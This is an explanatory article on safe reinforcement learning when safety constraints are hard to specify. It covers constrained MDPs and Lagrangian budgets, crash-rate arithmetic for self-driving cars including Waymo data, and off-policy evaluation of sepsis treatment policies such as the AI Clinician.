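# Data efficiency and safety in reinforcement learning when safety constraints are hard to specify

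## What does a safe learning agent have to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing what follows. Instead of being shown the right answer, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Programs have learned board games, video games and robot control this way, mostly in simulators, where a bad attempt wastes only computing time. On a road or in a hospital, a bad attempt can injure someone. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes two difficulties. In driving and healthcare, trying things out is too dangerous to allow long practice in the real environment. Safety constraints might make practice acceptable, but they are hard to specify in complex settings. For example, a household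 robot can safely drop a sponge but not a hot iron pot, and nobody can list every way to misuse a pot. The paper adds that relatively few methods can learn both quickly and safely under those conditions.

At each step, the agent observes the current state (such as its speed and the distance to the next car), chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, written π. A policy may specify one action for each state or assign probabilities to several. Each step is called an interaction, and a sequence of interactions with a beginning and an end, such as a single trip, is called an episode. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the average total reward per episode.

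Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The simplest scheme takes a random action on a small fraction of steps and the action that looks best on the rest. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most such schemes ignore risk, and that a helicopter learning to hover with one may crash constantly. Better schemes would not fully solve this, because an agent that starts with no knowledge has to enter a harmful state before it can label that state harmful. In a dangerous environment, some information must therefore come from outside the agent's own exploration.

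### Reward under a budget

The usual way to supply that information is a second number. Alongside the reward r(s, a), the designer attaches to each state s and action a a cost c(s, a) that measures how unsafe it is: 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, for instance. The designer also sets a budget b, the largest total cost a policy may run up. Cost function and budget together form the constraint, and the model that contains them is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write R(π) and C(π) for the expected total reward and the expected total cost of an episode under policy π:

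R(π) = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  and  C(π) = E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)].

The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

Suppose a car makes the same trip every day and can take either of two streets. A trip has a cost of 1 if the car brakes too late for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The fast street has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.3, which means the car brakes too late on an average of three trips in ten. The slow street has a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 0.1. If the budget is an expected cost of 0.2 per trip, always taking the fast street exceeds it, and always taking the slow street uses only half of it. If the car takes the fast street on a fraction p of its trips, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.2p, which reaches the budget at p = ½. The best policy is therefore to choose either street with equal probability each day, for an expected reward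 of 8.

A CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, as *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes, so the search has to include randomised policies such as the coin flip. A car that must commit to one street has to take the slow one and settle for 6. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) names medical decision-making as a field where a deterministic policy can be preferable to the best randomised one even though it performs worse, presumably because few patients would want their treatment chosen at random.

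Moving a trip from the slow street to the fast one gains 4 units of reward and adds 0.2 units of cost, so each unit of cost buys 4 / 0.2 = 20 units of reward. That figure is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ: the price per unit of cost that turns the constrained problem into one with a single score,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

At a penalty weight of 20, the fast street scores 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4 and the slow street scores 6 − 20 × 0.1 = 4. At 19 the fast street scores higher, so the car takes it every day and exceeds its budget. At 21 the slow street scores higher, so the car takes that one every day. No weight alone makes the car split its trips evenly, so the even split has to come from the budget. This is why a designer cannot safely replace the constraint with a guessed penalty subtracted from the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that such weights need tuning and do not guarantee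 that the policy will keep to its limit.

If the budget rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the car takes the fast street on three quarters of its trips and earns a reward of 9. Reward increases by 20 per unit of budget, so the extra 0.05 adds 1. A change that might pass for rounding in a specification therefore leads to 50% more fast trips. Below a budget of 0.1 no policy satisfies the constraint, and above 0.3 the constraint has no effect.

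In larger problems, the reward given up for safety also depends on the budget. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained one standard Lagrangian method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 on *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than raising it to 35 increased it. Somebody has to choose b, and the choice matters a good deal; García and Fernández list having to make this choice first among the drawbacks of the constrained approach.

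### Averages, probabilities and single steps

A CMDP budget limits average cost, so it still permits accidents in individual episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs zero cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

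They also measured the cost of bad episodes for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The worst tenth of episodes cost on average between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the range partly reflects an ordinary failure to meet the constraint. A clearer example is the algorithm constrained policy optimization on the task PointGoal1. Its average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also performed the task poorly, with a reward of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

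A designer concerned about individual bad episodes can instead require that the probability of any unsafe event during an episode stay below some δ. Kushwaha and colleagues mention such limits on the risk of a crash in spacecraft landing and the risk of death in intensive care. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, relates this constraint to the average one by showing that the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps the probability of a violation to at most 1 per cent. A budget of 25, as in both the CRAX and the Tetteh and Fleming experiments, doesn't limit the probability at all, because a probability can never exceed 1.

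A constraint on every step is stricter still. The car must keep its minimum distance at all times, and no single dose may exceed the maximum. If late braking can happen on either of the two streets, this constraint rules out both, and the car stays at home. Tossing a coin to decide does not help. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the general point that mixing a risky action with a safe one can be strictly better than using the safe one alone under an average constraint, but gains nothing under a per-step constraint, because the risky action still violates the constraint whenever it is chosen.

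Some authors, including Slack and colleagues, relax the per-step requirement by allowing a small chance of violation in each state. These chances add up over a long episode. If each step carries an independent violation risk of 0.001, an episode of 1,000 steps has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation.

Wachi and colleagues show that keeping an episode's total safety cost within a budget is equivalent to keeping each step's cost within whatever remains of the budget at that moment. An agent that observes its remaining budget can therefore treat a limit on the total as a limit on each step. They also note that requiring safety with certainty usually lowers reward, because fewer policies qualify.

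### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This can mean training safety (few violations while the agent learns), deployment safety (few violations by the finished policy), or both. Deployment safety may be all that matters for an agent that learns in a simulator, but both matter for one that learns on a real machine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly among the plainly unacceptable outcomes.

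Wachi and colleagues distinguish two groups of existing algorithms. Those that limit total cost are usually designed to be safe once learning has converged, and only encourage safety before then. Those designed to guarantee safety during training typically use per-step limits.

The Lagrange multiplier shows how an agent can end up safe after learning unsafely. An agent does not know in advance that the right price is 20. A common procedure starts from a low price and corrects it after each round of experience:

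λ ← λ + α(C(π) − b),

where α is a step size and λ never falls below zero. Put the two-street car through this with α = 10 and a starting price of 0. The fast street looks better, so the car takes it every day, at a cost 0.1 above the budget, and the price rises by 1. The fast street still looks better. The car spends its first twenty rounds over budget, and it spends them that way because the procedure uses the overspending to find the price.

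Experiments show the same gap on a larger scale. Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods through training on the easiest level of eight tasks, with 500 million simulated interactions per run. On a task where a humanoid robot must walk below a speed limit, all four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. Comparing only the finished policies would not have revealed this. P3O, which raises its penalty as violations occur, had the highest average learning speed but also violated the constraint most during training. On the humanoid task, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself.

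A method can learn fast without heavy violations, though. Two of the four methods used a Lagrange multiplier, and one of these damped the multiplier's swings with a controller like those in thermostats. The damped version learned almost as fast on average as the undamped one (0.48 against 0.51, where a higher score means good performance earlier in training) and had fewer violations on every task where either method had any.

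*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates three goals: a final policy that meets its safety threshold, a high reward, and few violations during training. More conservative exploration helps with the third, but it may keep the agent from finding a faster or safer route, since an action can look dangerous only because the agent has rarely tried it. Safety during training can therefore reduce safety in deployment, so neither is a reliable measure of the other.

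### What learning uses up

Data efficiency, in the sense of needing few interactions to reach a given performance, is one entry in a longer account. A learning method can consume four things:

- interactions, the steps the agent takes in the real or simulated environment;
- offline data, the experience that somebody recorded before learning began and to which the agent cannot add;
- human labels, the judgements people make about which states, actions or episodes are safe;
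- violations, the unsafe events or budget overruns that occur while the agent learns.

Interactions, labels and safety violations do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. A simulated interaction may cost a fraction of a cent, whereas a label takes a minute of a nurse's or an engineer's time and a violation on a public road may never be acceptable. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) treat the amount of training data that a safe policy requires as a separate question, and observe that few studies had addressed it.

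A method that reduces one of the four may increase another. Cautious exploration can reduce violations but require more interactions, because the agent takes longer to learn what it is allowed to do. P3O did roughly the reverse. Learning entirely from offline data needs no new interactions and, as Wachi and colleagues say, poses no risk during training, provided that enough data exists. But if the data comes from real cars or real patients, any accidents in it have already happened to someone. Slack and colleagues' method needs fewer interactions for a new task because it first learns from recordings of many earlier tasks, with each state and action labeled for success and for safety. Someone has to make those recordings, including the unsafe attempts, and label them.

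## Why is trial and error dangerous on the road?

A car explores by steering, accelerating or braking in ways whose results it cannot yet predict. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) made a real car explore by adding random noise to the steering angle and speed its policy chose. They had to tune the noise carefully. Larger disturbances exposed the agent to more of what the car could do, but the safety driver, who sat ready to take over, found them harder to anticipate.

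The safety driver has agreed to the car learning by trial and error, but pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists on a public road have not, and they may not know it is happening near them. If the car hits one of them, the agent's later learning cannot undo the injury.

Trial and error is also more dangerous with a larger vehicle. *FastRLAP* (2023) describes a small radio-controlled car that learned to race on real courses in under 20 minutes of practice, with no human intervention. It hit things as it learned, then recovered and carried on. Even Kendall's two-seater, which is light for a car, weighed 500 kg.

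A single accident can also end a programme. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recall that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a vehicle from the robotaxi company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Both companies' driverless programmes shut down. An untrained agent trying actions at random would have been far more dangerous than either car.

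### Steps, hours and crashes

Reinforcement learning papers usually give training budgets in steps, which makes it hard to see how much driving they involve. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced a widely used driving simulator, reports training an agent for 10 million steps. At ten decisions a second, that is nearly twelve days of nonstop driving. The paper calls this limited by the standards of the field, where hundreds of millions of steps are common. At the same pace, the 500 million interactions per run in the CRAX benchmark would take about 19 months.

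Kendall and colleagues found that a policy that chose actions at random needed a takeover every 7.35 metres on their test road. At 10 km/h, the top speed they allowed, that is one every 2.6 seconds. A car that drove this way for 278 hours and never improved would need about 378,000 takeovers. Not all of them would be crashes, because leaving the lane on an empty road may damage nothing, but many would be crashes if the street were lined with parked cars.

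An agent improves as it learns, so a collision rate averaged over training is more realistic. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted collisions while several algorithms learned to drive in a simulator for a million steps each, or about 28 hours at ten steps a second. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses past experience, averaged 7,940 collisions, or one every 13 seconds. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, averaged 45,120, or one every 2 seconds. At those rates, 10 million steps would produce roughly 79,000 and 451,000 collisions, although the rates would probably fall as training continued.

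The simulator is much harder to drive in than an ordinary street because it scatters obstacles along the road. Even the human demonstrators collided 23 times in 50,000 steps, about once every three and a half minutes, so comparing the algorithms with them is more informative than the raw counts. Per step, SAC collided about 17 times as often as the demonstrators, and PPO about 98 times as often.

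On real roads, people crash far less often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, gave the American rate as 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 278 hours of driving covers about 6,900 miles. Over that distance, an average driver would have about a 1 in 76 chance of a reported crash.

### Cars that have learned on real roads

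A few research groups have nevertheless let full-size vehicles learn outside a simulator, each with a way to stop the agent. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment where a car learned to steer from five measurements of its state, and a conventional controller took over whenever the car strayed too far from the centre of the track.

Kendall and colleagues relied on a safety driver instead. Their car had to follow a lane along 250 metres of private road using one camera. Its reward was the distance it covered before the driver took over, and an episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. The better of two versions compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers. After 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training, it drove the whole road without a takeover. The version that learned from raw images took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and still needed one takeover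 on its test drive.

These numbers are impressively small, but the team had already chosen the algorithm's settings in a simulator, and the task left out most of what makes driving dangerous. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team could stop and discard the episode. Kendall and colleagues also warn that an agent given this kind of reward might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

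In 2025, Li and colleagues trained an unmanned ground vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten a second, or a little under three hours. A supervisor could take over at any time, and the agent learned from these corrections instead of a reward. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone, and it later handled a second route on which it had not trained.

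In both experiments, people supervised the learning so that mistakes did not become crashes. In the second, the policy drove well in simple conditions but had to make more mistakes before it drove well in busier ones. Neither experiment was nearly long enough to show how often the finished policy would injure someone.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take. Suppose a car has a fatal failure on any given mile with probability F, independently of every other mile. The probability that it completes n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a run this clean must be improbable for a car whose rate is F, with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives

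(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C,  so  n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, so

n ≈ 3 / F.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the death rate per mile, F, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the required distance, n, is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This assumes that nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

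Testing for less severe harms takes much less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3 / F is about 3.9 million miles, and for reported crashes it is about 1.6 million.

The formula assumes that the car's driving policy stays the same for every mile. A learning agent changes its policy as it drives, so its early miles are evidence about an earlier policy, and strictly speaking, the count of miles starts again with each update.

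The rarity of deaths limits learning as well as testing. At the human rate of about one death per 92 million miles, a 278-hour training run covering 6,900 miles has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of including one. Suppose the designer sets the cost at 1 for a death and 0 for everything else. The agent will almost certainly measure a cost of zero, whether its policy is as safe as an average driver or ten times as deadly. Under the Lagrangian procedure described earlier, a measured cost below the budget reduces the weight given to cost, so the weight would fall to zero and stay there. The agent would then learn as if it had no constraint.

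An untrained agent fails often, but few of its failures involve rare hazards. A car that leaves its lane every seven metres can learn about lane keeping, but it seldom gets far enough to meet a child running out from behind a van. By the time it drives well enough to meet such cases, it has few failures of any kind to learn from. Kendall and colleagues expected the training signal in their own method to weaken as the agent improved and takeovers became less frequent.

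### What driverless mileage can now settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its Safety Impact page compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first two rows below are approximate counts calculated from the page's published rates or reductions.

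| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions, including 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

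Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion after studying about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only the crashes that met this test, Waymo had 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to injure.

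Whether Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate is therefore close to settled. More mileage has also reduced the uncertainty about particular types of victim, such as pedestrians. In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, which is compatible with anything from 97% fewer such crashes than human drivers to 69% more. Waymo's own figures now cover more than five times that distance.

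A difference in deaths is harder to show. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, while human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's figure partly because it counts every vehicle involved, and it leaves out freeways.) At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Against this benchmark, 3 / F is about 136 million miles, and Waymo has since driven twice that. However, Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, and it considers its mileage still too small to show a statistically significant difference.

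The averages are also of little use for judging safety in situations that make up a small share of the miles. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not show whether the cars were safe on freeways. Even if it had included freeways, a few closures would hardly have changed the average.

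The 271 million miles also include driving by many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo pools the versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare, and it evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road. Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Those companies publish little or no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate their crash rates.

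This evidence about deployed systems shows that a thoroughly tested system can be safer than human drivers, but it gives no reason to think that an agent could safely learn to drive in traffic from scratch.

### Learning without experimenting in traffic

Recent research mostly avoids exploration on the road. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) rejects large-scale trial and error in real environments as too risky and too costly. Instead, it reconstructs the scenes in which an expert had to take over and lets the agent practise there.

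*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recorded takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording lasts up to a minute, so the set totals at most 186 hours, less than the 278 hours of the simulated run above. These hours are far more informative because each recording centres on a moment when a person judged that the car needed help. After training on them, the driving model succeeded in 81.6% of test scenes, up from 70.9%. Those scenes were computer reconstructions of real ones, so the improvement has yet to be shown in traffic.

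Mistakes are more dangerous on highways because speeds are higher. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses among five actions: speed up, slow down, hold speed, or change lane to the left or right. A rule based on safe distance determines which of up to 11 neural networks may act. The safe distance is the gap a car needs to stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. For example, if both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a driver who takes one second to react needs a gap of 30 metres. If the car ahead can brake at 9 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 36 metres.

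Yan and colleagues report that their method was substantially safer and more efficient than the alternatives they tested, but all the results come from simulation. They used CARLA with a virtual-reality driving rig, and the agent received the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle from the simulator. A real car has to estimate these from cameras, radar or laser scanners, and it can make only a rough estimate of how hard the car ahead can brake.

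## Why can treatment policies rarely be learned by trial and error on patients?

Medicine has its own form of trial and error, the randomised trial, in which chance decides which treatment each patient receives. Patients agree to take part, or relatives agree for them. Researchers compare treatments only when informed doctors are unsure which is better, which ethicists call clinical equipoise. A monitoring committee reviews the results as they arrive and can stop the trial early if one treatment is clearly harmful or clearly better.

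Free exploration includes none of these protections. The agent may try an action whose result every doctor on the ward could predict. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. If an agent chose a dose of each every four hours and picked at random on one decision in ten, it would make 18 decisions over three days, and about 85% of patients would receive at least one random treatment. Some patients in shock would get nothing, and some who needed nothing would get a large dose. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, call trial and error on real patients "patently unethical".

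A clinical trial avoids the risks of trial and error by comparing a few strategies that doctors already consider reasonable, but this also limits what it can find. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* that even a trial with three or four groups may not cover all the ways of using vasopressors. Researchers who want to search more widely therefore learn from hospital records, which exposes no patient to new risk. It is then hard to tell whether the learned policy is better than the doctors' decisions without using it on patients.

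### Estimating a policy's value without using it

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains the usual method, importance sampling, using sepsis as an example. Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have.

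At each decision, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it for a patient in that state. Then multiply these ratios over the whole stay. Patient n's weight is

wₙ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ).

Suppose a patient received two treatments in sequence. Doctors choose the first for 50% of similar patients and the new policy would choose it for 80%, a ratio of 1.6. For the second, the figures are 60% and 90%, a ratio of 1.5. The patient's weight is 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4, so the patient counts as 2.4 patients. If the new policy would never have chosen one of the treatments, the weight is zero and the patient drops out of the calculation. Nobody records the doctors' probabilities, so researchers estimate them from how often doctors chose each treatment for similar patients.

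If Rₙ is the patient's total reward (+100 for survival and −100 for death, say), the estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average

V = Σₙ wₙRₙ / Σₙ wₙ.

A simpler version divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight. It is correct on average, but Gottesman and colleagues found that its estimates on sepsis records were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Most medical studies therefore use the weighted version despite its slight bias.

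The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. It is commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. Suppose 10,000 patients each had 20 decisions, and the new policy recommends a single treatment for every state. If doctors chose that treatment 80% of the time at each decision, about 1.15% of patients (0.8²⁰) received the recommended treatment every time. About 115 patients then have a weight of about 87 each and the other 9,885 have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is about 115. If one patient in five dies, 10,000 patients are enough to estimate the death rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, but 115 are only enough to estimate it to within about 7. Most treatments could be expected to change the death rate by less than that.

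Real cases can be worse. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to disagree with the policy. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

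One remedy is to stay close to what doctors already do. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, learned a policy for when to give diuretics, which drain excess fluid, to hospital patients who needed oxygen. The policy's only decision, made once a day, was whether to give the drug. In 36 of the 60 patient states, it left the decision to doctors. It recommended the doctors' majority choice in 22 and the opposite in 2. Its effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 hospital stays. Without the rule that deferred to doctors, every policy's effective sample size fell below 10% of the validation data, too low to evaluate any of them reliably. But a policy that mostly agrees with doctors cannot improve on them much. The estimated death rate fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the confidence interval for that difference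 just reached zero.

An estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large, because the weights adjust only for what the records contain. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 mildly ill patients receive a drug, and 5% of them die, compared with 10% of the other 800. Of 1,000 severely ill patients, 800 receive the drug, and 50% of them die, compared with 60% of the other 200. The drug saves lives in both groups, yet 41% of all treated patients die and only 20% of the untreated. If the records include severity, an analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. If the records omit it, severity is an unmeasured confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and adding more patients will not remove the error. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that reinforcement learning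 from records assumes there are no unmeasured confounders, which is rarely true.

Zero weights can cause a similar error. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and one weighted estimator ranked it above both the doctors and the learned policy. The estimator gave zero weight to every patient who had received either treatment, and the remaining patients were at lower risk to begin with.

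### The AI Clinician dispute

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston, as described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. In each state, the policy picks one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

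The researchers counted how often each treatment was followed by each new state, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward in the resulting model. They repeated this for 500 ways of grouping patients and kept the model whose policy had the best lower confidence bound. On 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. The death rate was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

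That last pattern is weak evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, also found it for a policy that recommended random doses and for one that recommended none. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so most policies that recommend small doses will seem right.

Jeter and colleagues focused on the estimated values. In the 2018 paper's own results, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the method could overrate the AI Clinician too. If the policy disagrees with doctors about the sickest patients, those patients get no weight in the policy's score, so their deaths lower the doctors' score but not the policy's. Summarizing patient data in four-hour steps could also mislead the AI Clinician. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one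 step, and the summary then shows a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. They rebuilt the method with one-hour steps on 5,366 patients and described one whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the policy advised no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well only because the estimator kept the healthiest patients, but said the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also said that Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model on a narrower group of patients, all of whom had received both treatments.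 Komorowski and colleagues had limited their own policy to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

The objection about the single patient is fair, because the AI Clinician never advised on that case. The defence of the estimated value is weaker, because it includes the concession that the estimator can rank an obviously bad policy above doctors. The fact that the AI Clinician recommends more of one drug rules out only the crudest form of that error.

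Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, avoided the complaint about a different model by running the developers' own code on the same database. They looked for surprising recommendations, used the model to simulate what would follow, and compared the simulation with the patient's medical notes. One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen only 6 of the 632 times this state occurred in the training data.

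All 6 of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the common treatment, so the model rated the rare treatment higher. But if the true survival rate were 92% for both, six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time, and the model did not adjust for the small sample. The policy recommended rare treatments in other states too. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states, while doctors' usual choice included one in only 1 state. Those 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data.

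Ji and colleagues also found that in 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in survival and discharge, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% of the real ones. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharge. One likely cause is that the developers cut off every record after 20 steps and treated the cut as the end of the stay, so the model learned that a critically ill patient might leave at any moment. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues had defended the model by showing that simulated and real stays averaged nearly the same length, 14.5 and 14.4 steps. Ji and colleagues showed that, despite the similar averages, too many of the simulated stays were very short.

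These faults show that a policy can have a high estimated value even when some of its advice is based on data from six patients. They do not prove that the AI Clinician's advice would have harmed patients overall.

### When should vasopressin start?

In their study, OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues asked the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock. These patients usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first, and doctors disagree about when to add the second drug. The learned rule covers only whether to start vasopressin, a choice made every hour for up to 120 hours. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

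The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They checked it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In that external group, the rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than received it, and at an earlier stage of illness.

| External validation, 10,217 patients | Doctors | Learned rule |
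|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctor's decision matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were about half as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same. Three simple rules, including one to start vasopressin once lactate passes a threshold, were associated with worse survival than the doctors' own decisions.

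This is an association because no doctor was following the rule. Doctors whose treatment matched it had their own reasons, and they may also have given those patients better care in other ways. For example, Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that a team that starts vasopressin early may also be watching the patient more closely. The records also omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, both of which affect survival.

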